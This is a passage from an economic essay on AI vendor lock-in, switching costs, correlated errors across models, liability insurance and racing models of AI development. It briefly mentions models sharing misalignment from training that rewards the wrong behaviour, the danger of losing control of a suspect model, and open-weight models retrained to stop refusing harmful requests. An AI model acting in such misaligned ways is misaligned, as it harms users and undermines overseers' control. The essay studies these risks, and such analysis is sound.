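A rival model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives switching a very different role. In this model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms lose reputation or pay fines when such accidents happen, and both the firms and the provider can pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may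 spend too little, because the firms' fees give it only part of the benefit.

Tsoy then sketches a version with several providers, so that firms can threaten to switch. The threat lowers the fees but leaves spending on safety unchanged, because it gives the firm a larger share of the gain from using AI without changing the value of an extra unit of safety training. Some difficulty in switching is necessary in this version, because without it the providers would undercut one another until none made a profit and they left the market.

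The two models differ mainly in who pays for accidents and who can prevent them. In Tsoy's model, accidents always cost money for the deployer, which can retrain the system with its own data. In the Bath model, only the vendor can make the system safer, and it pays only when there is evidence of harm. A travel agency's chatbot is probably closer to Tsoy's model, while a flaw that only the AI's maker can change is closer to the Bath model. Tsoy also leaves catastrophic risks out of the analysis. So lock-in is likely to matter more for safety when customers can't repair the system themselves.

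### Keeping options open while safety is uncertain

Lock-in would be a concern even if every vendor did its best, because nobody yet knows which systems will prove safest. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He advised, among other things, keeping several technical options available, not relying heavily on any one of them, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

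Economists have a more precise version of this advice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that it can be better to delay an irreversible decision when its consequences are uncertain and more information is on the way. The gain from waiting is called the quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a country could clear for farming. If the country clears the forest now, it cannot get it back if it later learns that a valuable species lived there. If it waits and no such species is found, it can still clear the forest. A cost-benefit study that compares only clearing now with preserving the forest permanently leaves out the value of waiting, and so makes clearing look better than it is.

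A firm that must use some AI can't wait in this way, but it can avoid committing itself to one system. Suppose two systems are equally good, each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost the buyer 50, and researchers will discover any flaw before it does damage. A buyer locked into one system expects to lose 10% of 50, or 5. A buyer who can switch freely loses only if both systems are flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance of that is 1%, so she expects to lose 0.5. The freedom to switch is therefore worth 4.5 to her, even though neither system is the better choice when she buys.

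A switching cost reduces the gain. The buyer will want to switch if her own system is flawed and the other is sound, which has a 9% chance of happening. With a switching cost of 40, her expected loss would be 4.1, only slightly lower than under full lock-in. If portability cut the switching cost to 15, her expected loss would fall to 1.85.

The benefit of flexibility also has to exceed its cost. A firm may have to run two systems side by side, train staff on both and give up features that only one vendor offers. If this costs more than 4.5 in the example, the firm is better off committing. Measured values of waiting vary widely. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified protecting more forest, but mattered less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. It also cites a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, in which 158 people valued being able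 to wait a year and learn more at over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result can be applied directly to AI.

The assumption that researchers find the flaw in time is doubtful. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 24 leading AI models, observes that people increasingly discover safety failures through real harm. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, although AI use also grew quickly. If half of all flaws are discovered only when they cause the buyer's loss, her expected loss with free switching rises from 0.5 to 2.75. She still benefits from being able to leave, and the benefit is larger than this figure suggests if the flaw would keep doing damage or if she can learn from someone else's accident.

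The argument also requires that the buyer can get the information without committing herself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed decision-makers would learn with time, whatever they decided about the development. But people learn about many AI flaws only by using the systems, so a firm that holds back entirely may learn little and depend on others to take the risk. For such flaws, the argument supports trying several systems on a small scale rather than waiting.

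### Flaws that several systems share

Being able to switch doesn't help a buyer if the other system has the same flaw. In the example, if the two systems are always both flawed or both sound, a buyer who can switch expects to lose 5, the same as a locked-in buyer. If a flaw in one system means the other has a 50% chance of being flawed, the buyer who can switch expects to lose 2.5.

AI systems from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors matched, even between companies. The buyer in the example still needs to know how often the second system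 fails when the first one does, which the 60% figure doesn't show because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on all 568 of its forecasting questions and finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs may be responsible. But some of the agreement probably comes from the questions themselves, because an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers can call agreement excessive only by comparing it with how much they would expect independent systems to agree, and that different baselines give different answers.

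Wrong answers to exam questions are also a rather indirect proxy for serious safety flaws. The case that different developers' models share misalignment rests more on theory. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, are not specific to one developer's methods. It therefore recommends that a developer that learns of severe misalignment in a competitor's model explain why it expects its own models to be different.

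Some flaws belong to a single vendor, such as a careless update, a security hole in one product or weak safeguards against misuse. Lock-in does the most harm in these cases, because a safer system exists but the customer can't easily switch to it. When all the systems share a flaw, switching doesn't help. The customer would need to be able to stop using AI for that task until the flaw was fixed. A hospital that uses AI to read charts, for example, can stop only if it still has enough staff who can read them.

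## The view that buyers will stay free to choose

People who expect buyers to stay free to choose accept that a few companies came to dominate search and social media. They doubt AI will go the same way, because they think it lacks the features that let those companies get so far ahead. Economists say a market "tips" when a leader's advantage reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

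The main study on this side is *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025). It compared the economics of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) with those of search and social media, counted company takeovers between 2015 and 2025, and surveyed 323 people, most of them in management. Chiara Farronato teaches at Harvard Business School. Her three co-authors work for Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, and have advised technology firms on competition questions about AI, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the group had collected its data. *Contested Ground* discloses these ties, which matter because firms under investigation would like regulators to believe that the market is open.

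### The argument in steps

1. A chatbot works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one, so users can leave one at a time.
2. Buyers can run several systems at once.
3. Developers release new models every few months, and each release gives buyers a reason to compare again.
4. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain available if commercial vendors become too expensive or careless.
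5. A vendor therefore has to keep earning its customers, and one that lets its system become unsafe will lose them.

The point about friends is the strongest. A parent can't leave the class messaging app on her own, but she can move from ChatGPT to Claude without any other parent noticing. Asoni and colleagues observe that most AI tools serve individuals without connecting them to one another, so network effects are weak.

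They also name two other forces that helped search and social media to tip, and find both weak in AI. The first is learning from users. When someone skips the first two search results and clicks the third, the search engine gets a clear correction. A chatbot gets a less clear signal, since a person who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. The second is a price of zero. Nobody can undercut a free search engine, but AI takes a lot of computing power to run, so vendors charge for their better models and a newcomer can compete on price.

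The market's short history fits this account. OpenAI looked uncatchable in early 2023, yet by the autumn of 2024 many models had matched or passed its GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to payments data in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's growth slowed a few months later, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. The investment firm a16z, which discloses a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 very large companies and found the market "too dynamic" to name a lasting winner.

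But frequent releases help some buyers much more than others. Suppose the best model changes every six months. A buyer with a switching cost of 40 would need the new model to be worth 80 more a year to recover that cost before the next change. A buyer who already uses several systems, and can redirect her work at a cost of 2, would need a gain of only 4 a year. So the third step depends heavily on the second.

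Open-weight models limit how far a vendor can exploit its customers, even if few of them ever switch. Suppose a vendor's system is worth 100 a year to a firm, and a free model is worth 80 but costs 10 to run. The firm would come out 70 ahead with the free model, so the vendor can't charge more than 30 plus the firm's cost of switching. A firm that runs a downloaded copy also decides when to change it, so it would have avoided the forced migrations that followed OpenAI's changes to GPT-3.5.

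Open weights have both benefits and risks as a fallback for safety. A hospital can test one version thoroughly and keep using it, which helps prevent errors. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and no vendor monitors for misuse.

### The takeovers and the survey

Asoni and colleagues divide the industry into five layers: chip factories (about five companies), chip design, computing, AI models (about 85) and applications (about 1,600). Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia made 88 acquisitions across these layers, and all the other firms in chips, computing and models made 102. Most of the acquisitions were of application companies.

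A market in which six firms make nearly half the purchases doesn't look open. The researchers reply that such moves can also create competitors. Nvidia, for example, has backed newer cloud companies that compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both readings fit the figures, partly because the purchase of a tiny start-up counts the same as a takeover worth billions.

In the May 2025 survey, 80.4% of the 281 respondents who answered the question about models said their organisation used more than one, and 38.4% said it used four or more. The share using more than one ranged from 69% in manufacturing to 91% in technology. Asoni and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are hedging against lock-in.

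The percentages are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The invitations went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital technology, and only 0.5% of the recipients took part. People who join such a list and then fill in a survey about AI probably work in organisations that experiment more than most. The figures also describe whole organisations, so a company counts as using two models if its lawyers use one and its programmers another, even if neither group could easily change. Many respondents also reported that they were still experimenting and had not yet built AI into their core work. Trying several products at that stage is natural, and is little evidence of how easily a firm could drop one later. In cloud computing, an older market, only 47.4% of respondents' organisations used more than one provider.

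*Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, concludes that the market "may stay contestable longer" than search and social media did, but warns that a firm can still lock itself in through messy, unmanaged adoption.

### How the market could still tip

Asoni and colleagues were describing the personal tools of mid-2025, and they say the missing forces could return as AI products use more of their users' data. An assistant that learns one customer's habits makes that customer reluctant to leave, as the wildlife photographer was with Gemini, but gives the vendor no advantage with anyone else. If an assistant learns from all its customers, every new user improves it for the others, and the leader's advantage grows. Coding tools may be moving toward learning from all their customers, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, which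 is a much clearer signal than the end of a conversation.

The best reply is that the earliest data usually improves a system the most. If each tenfold increase in users brought the same improvement, a vendor with 100 million users would be ahead of a vendor with 10 million by only one such improvement, and a better training method could easily make up the difference. Nobody outside the companies knows whether returns diminish that quickly.

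A company's lead could also compound without any help from users. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Anthropic's product chief wants products that create "a flywheel effect", and that the product chief counts Claude Code, its programming tool, as one because it could help write future models. Mowshowitz interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If a lead did compound this way, buyers could leave the leader only for something much worse. Several companies are chasing the same goal, and so far none has kept the lead for long, but that record comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

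Bundling is a problem for the argument about prices, because an AI assistant that comes with a phone or an office subscription has no separate price for a newcomer to undercut. People can still add a second assistant, and many respondents to the Harvard survey worked in organisations that combined Microsoft's Copilot with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The firm that does the bundling may also choose among model makers. Kahn reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of Copilot's spreadsheet and presentation work to Claude because Claude did it better. But Microsoft made that choice for the office workers who use Copilot. Bundling can therefore leave competition between model makers intact while taking the choice away from users.

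The most serious objection, though still largely hypothetical, concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and increasingly deal with other agents. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent works more smoothly with suppliers' agents from the same maker, saving the firm 20 a year multiplied by the share of its partners who use that maker. If 70% of its partners use maker A and 30% use maker B, choosing A saves 14 and choosing B saves 6. The firm would then choose B only if B's agent were worth over 8 a year more to it in other respects, including safety. Each firm that picks A widens the gap for the next one, a network effect that chatbots lack.

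A common standard would remove it, much as shared email standards let people write to one another whichever provider they use. If every agent worked equally well with every other, both makers would offer the full saving of 20 and the firm could choose on quality alone. Firms that use several vendors have good reason to demand such a standard, and so do the smaller vendors. A clear market leader has much less reason to agree to one, so the best time to settle it is probably before any vendor has a secure lead.

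Even if none of this happens, buyers may have few vendors to choose from. Pierre Azoulay of MIT and two co-authors expect control over specialised infrastructure to leave the market with a few key players, according to MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*. A buyer could still switch easily among, say, three vendors, but she would have less chance of finding one whose system is safe enough.

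### A race to the top on safety

Freedom to switch rewards safer systems only if customers want safety. Some developers say they do. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values a "race to the top" in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that "the market agrees". Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells Claude partly on its reputation for safety, and in October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. As a public benefit corporation, it must legally weigh its stated mission alongside its shareholders' returns, according to its *Form S-1* (2026).

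The claim combines two mechanisms. In the first, customers prefer the safer product and rivals copy it to win them back. In the second, a company succeeds while being cautious, and its example makes it harder for rivals and governments to accept less caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the second when he answered a critic in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei thinks the strategy works only if the company using it is at the frontier.

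The argument for customer pressure is most convincing for faults that customers notice. If a model invents facts or leaks company secrets, buyers complain, the vendor hurries to fix the fault, and competitors have to match the fix. Salesforce told Kahn that its own customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But Kahn concludes that Claude won business customers largely because it performed better, especially at writing code.

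Safeguards that protect third parties can lose a company customers. Anthropic's controls on biology questions are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and Amodei said that rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitches against the company. He listed the controls among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. Another was holding back its strongest models from February until June 2026 while it built better safeguards against hacking. He thinks this delay used up much of a lead of several months. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up business to be cautious, but poor evidence that caution brings in business.

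Rivals have nevertheless adopted some of the same practices. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some companies had added filters against bioweapons similar to its own, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require the kind of published risk framework it had pioneered. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but says it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. *Two Anthropics* (2026) sensibly objects that companies facing the same regulators might have converged anyway, so the resemblance between their frameworks doesn't prove a race to the top. Separating the two explanations would require evidence that rivals adopted a measure soon after Anthropic did and before any regulator seemed likely to ask for it.

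Competition can also weaken a leading vendor's safety commitments. Anthropic once said it would delay models that might pose unacceptable risks. Under its revised policy of February 2026, such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it has no lead over its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" asks Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A defender could answer that a cautious company that pauses alone lets less cautious ones take the lead, and then can't set an example. That is a fair reply, but it implies that competition limits how much safety any one vendor can offer.

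Amodei himself no longer relies on competition to make AI systems safer. In November 2026 he proposed legislation for the leading AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers keep a suspect model out of use, by choice or because they are required to.

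## The view that requirements and concentration can make AI safer

Customers may never pay enough for safety measures that mainly protect other people. Some people who accept this see compulsory AI use as an opportunity, because if a bank or hospital has to use AI, an insurer or regulator can attach safety conditions that few customers would ask for. A related argument is that having few vendors helps, because they may race less recklessly and are easier to inspect.

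### Safety conditions from insurers

American fire insurers attached conditions of this kind to electrical goods. At the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, fires kept breaking out in the jute that covered the Palace of Electricity, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. The city's fire insurers asked William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, for help. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 worth of equipment, and two regional insurers' associations helped to pay for it. Merrill's first test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos insulating paper that its maker said would neither burn nor absorb water. He couldn't make it burn, but it did absorb water, so it was unsuitable as insulation.

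The laboratory ran about 1,000 tests in its first five years, and in 1898 it published a list of approved fittings and devices, which also received a label. In 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), sponsored by the National Board of Fire Underwriters. It was chartered to test appliances under contract with their makers and to advise insurers on them. From 1905 its inspectors visited factories to check that manufacturers kept to the standard, and by 1907 they worked in 67 cities.

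This kind of testing can lead buyers to choose safer products even when they don't value safety. Suppose tested wiring costs a builder $20 a year more than untested wiring but lowers the fire insurance premium by $30. A builder who can't tell good wiring from bad and doesn't care will still choose the tested kind.

Public authorities then added legal force. Private bodies, chiefly the International Code Council and the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896, draft American fire and building codes. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, state and local governments almost always adopt these codes because insurers reinforce them through their grading and pricing.

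Insurers seem to have had less influence over goods that people bought without consulting them. Electric irons became popular after 1912 even though early models often started fires, and UL did not list one until 1926. The histories also don't measure how many fires the testing prevented.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers must carry liability insurance. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid for its mistakes. Manufacturers' fees have funded it since about 1916, which he thinks still works for household goods because the person a faulty toaster burns is usually the one who bought it. But much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never chose the system. If developers pick and pay their own auditors, he expects them to look for lenient ones, as issuers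 of securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it misjudges a developer.

The Institute for Law & AI lists tools insurers could use, including safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practices, and audits. But insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include insurers and staff of an AI insurance company.

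### Simulated firms with and without insurance

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested AI insurance in a simulated economy of 300 firms (197 small, 69 medium-sized and 34 large). A single language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to use AI, which of four vendors to hire and whether to buy insurance. An AI agent carried out office tasks such as cleaning up files and updating records, and its failures became losses for the firms. The researchers ran the 300-day simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

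In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, insurance raised the share of firms using AI at the end from 75% to 84%, cut the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33, and raised the economy's total capital by about 2%. It also lengthened the average vendor contract from 56.8 to 65.9 three-day rounds. These results suggest that insurance spreads the cost of failures and encourages AI use, but they can't show that it makes AI safer, because the researchers kept the AI agent's failures the same with and without insurance.

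One simulated firm, a medium-sized financial company, felt forced to adopt AI and still chose a safer vendor. It was cautious at first, then noticed how many others were using AI and reasoned that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer". It hired Vendor Alpha, the most expensive of the four, because it judged safety and accuracy more important in finance than saving money. Alpha charged 2,800 and the cheapest vendor charged 1,200, but the same failure cost Alpha's customers about 40% less.

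The case shows that compulsion and choice can coexist, at least in a simulation. Yuan and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. The insurers charged Alpha's customers less for the same cover, but firms hired a vendor before they asked for a quote, so the case is not evidence that insurance steers firms towards safer vendors.

Simulated firms are weak evidence about real ones, partly because the researchers programmed in some of the pressure to keep up, by lowering the score a firm needed to adopt AI as more of its neighbours adopted it. The financial firm could also see that Alpha was safer, which real buyers often can't. Insured firms could not become careless, and vendors could not improve or neglect their products.

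The results also depend on how the firms make decisions. When the researchers replaced the language model with fixed rules in the same insured market, only 41% of firms ended up insured, compared with 82% before, and an average of 4.67 went bankrupt. A language model may also be a poor stand-in for many different managers. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a 2026 study of a game about AI development, reports that leading language models play it in more extreme and less varied ways than people do.

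### Why fewer competitors may race less

Insurance puts pressure on developers from outside, whereas the argument for concentration is about the pressure they put on one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early mathematical version of it. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a level of skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
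- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is its "enmity" towards the others, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

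Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *se*/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

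*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ/(*en*) is greater than 1

Extra teams therefore make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose if it is careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the five teams choose 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%.

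Teams that know only their own skill take risks when they are weak, because they would otherwise probably lose. If everyone's skill is public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* = 1. The leader then chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it took more care, the runner-up could profitably cut its own precautions far enough to overtake. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1:

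| Importance of skill (µ) | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| 10 | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Its own skill | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | Everyone's skill | 10% | 22% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

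The case for concentration depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution. Burnat and Davidson's single vendor, by contrast, neglects safety because its customers bear the harm and it usually escapes a penalty. Having fewer competitors may therefore help prevent a catastrophe that would also ruin the developer, but do much less to prevent everyday harms to other people. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down and that the race happens only once, so teams can't build trust or punish a reckless rival.

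### Newer models of the race

Economists have since built models closer to today's AI companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Each firm shifts towards speed as more firms enter. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hit them anyway. Below that number, giving each firm more resources can make the race safer. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

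Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how the number of laboratories affects the risk of catastrophe. He starts from a scenario by AI Futures in which three racing laboratories have a 75% chance of causing one, and calls his figures illustrative. With two laboratories, the chance falls to 53%, and with four or five it rises to 81%. Keeping three laboratories but setting a common limit on the computing power each may use for capability research would cut the chance to 6%, but would lengthen the dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69. In this model, a binding rule reduces the risk much more than removing a competitor does.

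Two competitors can still race dangerously. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on two profit-seeking firms, concludes that the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants' choices also depended on what their opponent had just done.

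Competition doesn't always speed firms up, either. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's experience with a similar one.

A rule that requires safety work without limiting speed would help less. In Gan's model, requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, rather than 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The laboratories partly offset the improvement by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves less computing power for customers. Gan expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

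### Fewer companies to inspect, one standard to keep

A small number of suppliers would also be easier to inspect. Asoni and colleagues counted about 85 companies that make AI models, but Trout and colleagues report that just three providers account for over 80% of deployments. A regulator with 30 inspectors could send ten to each of those three and cover most AI use. If it spread them over all 85 companies, each inspector would have nearly three to watch. In theory, it matters a great deal that inspectors answer to neither the vendor nor its customers. In Burnat and Davidson's example, an independent audit was enough to prevent all harm.

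However, concentration helps a regulator more with faults in widely used products than with deliberate misuse, because attackers can run open-weight models where no inspector will see them.

Lock-in can also protect a good standard. If insurers, building inspectors and shops all ask for the same safety mark, a manufacturer that wants to sell cheaper, untested goods has to persuade all of them to change. The difficulty of switching, which can trap people with an inferior product, in this case prevents safety from falling. It also explains why binding rules appeal to people who worry about racing between laboratories. In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

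### Bad standards and shared failures

Lock-in would protect a bad standard as firmly as a good one, and a standard for AI could easily become outdated. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. They recommend judging a system by testing what it can do now. Weil says that insurers usually renew commercial liability policies each year and could reassess a developer whenever it trained a much stronger model.

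These replies are convincing for frequent accidents. If a wiring standard is too weak, houses burn down, insurers lose money and someone tightens the standard. But a standard that doesn't cover a rare catastrophe may cost insurers nothing for years, so they get no such warning.

Another objection is that customers of the same supplier may all make the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can leave a group worse off even if the shared system is more accurate than each member's own judgement and never breaks down.

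Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. An algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. Each firm's own recruiters do so 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, and the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 85% of the time. If both rely on their recruiters, the first firm hires the good candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm has a 70% chance of preferring the good candidate to the remaining weak one. One of the two firms therefore hires the good candidate 88% of the time, because the second firm judges the candidates independently.

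Each firm would still choose the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good candidate by using it too, and 40.5% with its own recruiters. If its rival uses recruiters, the firm's chance is 50.5% with the algorithm and 44% with its own recruiters. So both firms fall into another collective trap, adopting the algorithm and getting a 42.5% chance each, when each would have had 44% if both had used recruiters.

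The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 analysis of a similar hiring market, calculates an upper limit on the loss and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open how much they matter in other models. An average can also hide who bears the loss. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper, examines whether a shared system's mistakes lead every employer to reject the same people.

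Shared failures are a bigger problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer will usually pay about $10 million a year. If all the firms use one vendor and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Yuan and colleagues left such common failures out of their simulation. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that they can't yet cover, such as those from a failure at a major model provider. So concentration undermines the argument from insurance, because insurers would stop covering the failures that a concentrated market makes more likely.

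Defenders of concentration can reasonably argue that a shared supplier can protect every customer at once with a single correction, though this depends on someone noticing the fault before it does serious damage. They can also reasonably argue that having more suppliers adds less variety than it appears to, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

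### Who controls the regulator?

A dominant supplier may also gain influence over the officials who regulate it, which economists call regulatory capture. If most of a country's hospitals rely on one vendor, the government cannot easily order that vendor to shut down its system. The regulator may also depend on the vendor's staff to explain how the system works. Rules written under these conditions could protect the vendor from smaller competitors and do little for safety.

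Bueno de Mesquita answers part of this charge in the UChicago Harris summary. Large AI companies that call for regulation may simply want relief from the pressure to cut corners, because a rule that also binds their rivals lets them slow down without falling behind. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules they help to write will be good.

Weil's plan would leave less room for regulatory capture. The government would set a minimum amount of insurance and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers judged the AI systems. Vendors would have to convince companies with their own money at risk. But if there were only three large AI developers to insure, an insurer might avoid asking for too much for fear of losing one. Private insurers also couldn't cover the largest catastrophes. Weil still wants public oversight of those risks, and because the possible harm is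 greatest there, a captured regulator would do the most damage.

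## What earlier technologies show

People who predict the future of AI use often argue from older technologies, such as cars, search engines and electrical goods. Social media, electronic health records, India's identity number, Walmart's radio tags and the typewriter keyboard are useful for checking these arguments because they turned out so differently. For each one, it matters what made it hard to refuse, whether people ended up tied to one supplier, and whether they could still choose a better or safer product.

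### Social media

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much American college students value TikTok and Instagram. They found that many students use the apps but would prefer that nobody had them. This is the best-documented case of a collective trap.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues recruited undergraduates through College Pulse, a company that runs student surveys, according to a 2024 draft of the paper. In July 2023 they surveyed 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users. In August and September they surveyed 235 Instagram users, 25 non-users and, for comparison, 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps. These totals exclude people who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with the researchers' summary of their answers. The students' average age was 21, and about two-thirds were women.

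Asking people what an app is worth invites careless answers, so the researchers tied the answers to real payments. Each user accepted or rejected a series of payments for deactivating her account for four weeks, until the researchers knew her minimum to within $20. A computer would then draw an amount at random. If the researchers selected her and the amount was at least her minimum, she could leave the app and collect the money. If the amount was lower, she would keep the app and get no money. These rules gave users a reason to answer honestly. For example, a student who would accept $50 but holds out for $100 gets no money when the computer draws $70, although she would rather have taken the $70 than kept the app.

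Each user faced three versions of the choice:

1. She leaves alone, and everyone else at her university carries on as before.
2. She leaves after the researchers have offered the other participating students money to leave too.
3. She decides for everyone. Either all the participating students leave, including her, or none of them does. She can also give up money to make everyone leave.

The researchers said they would carry out one of the last two versions only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at her university. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief, give these results for current users:

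| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

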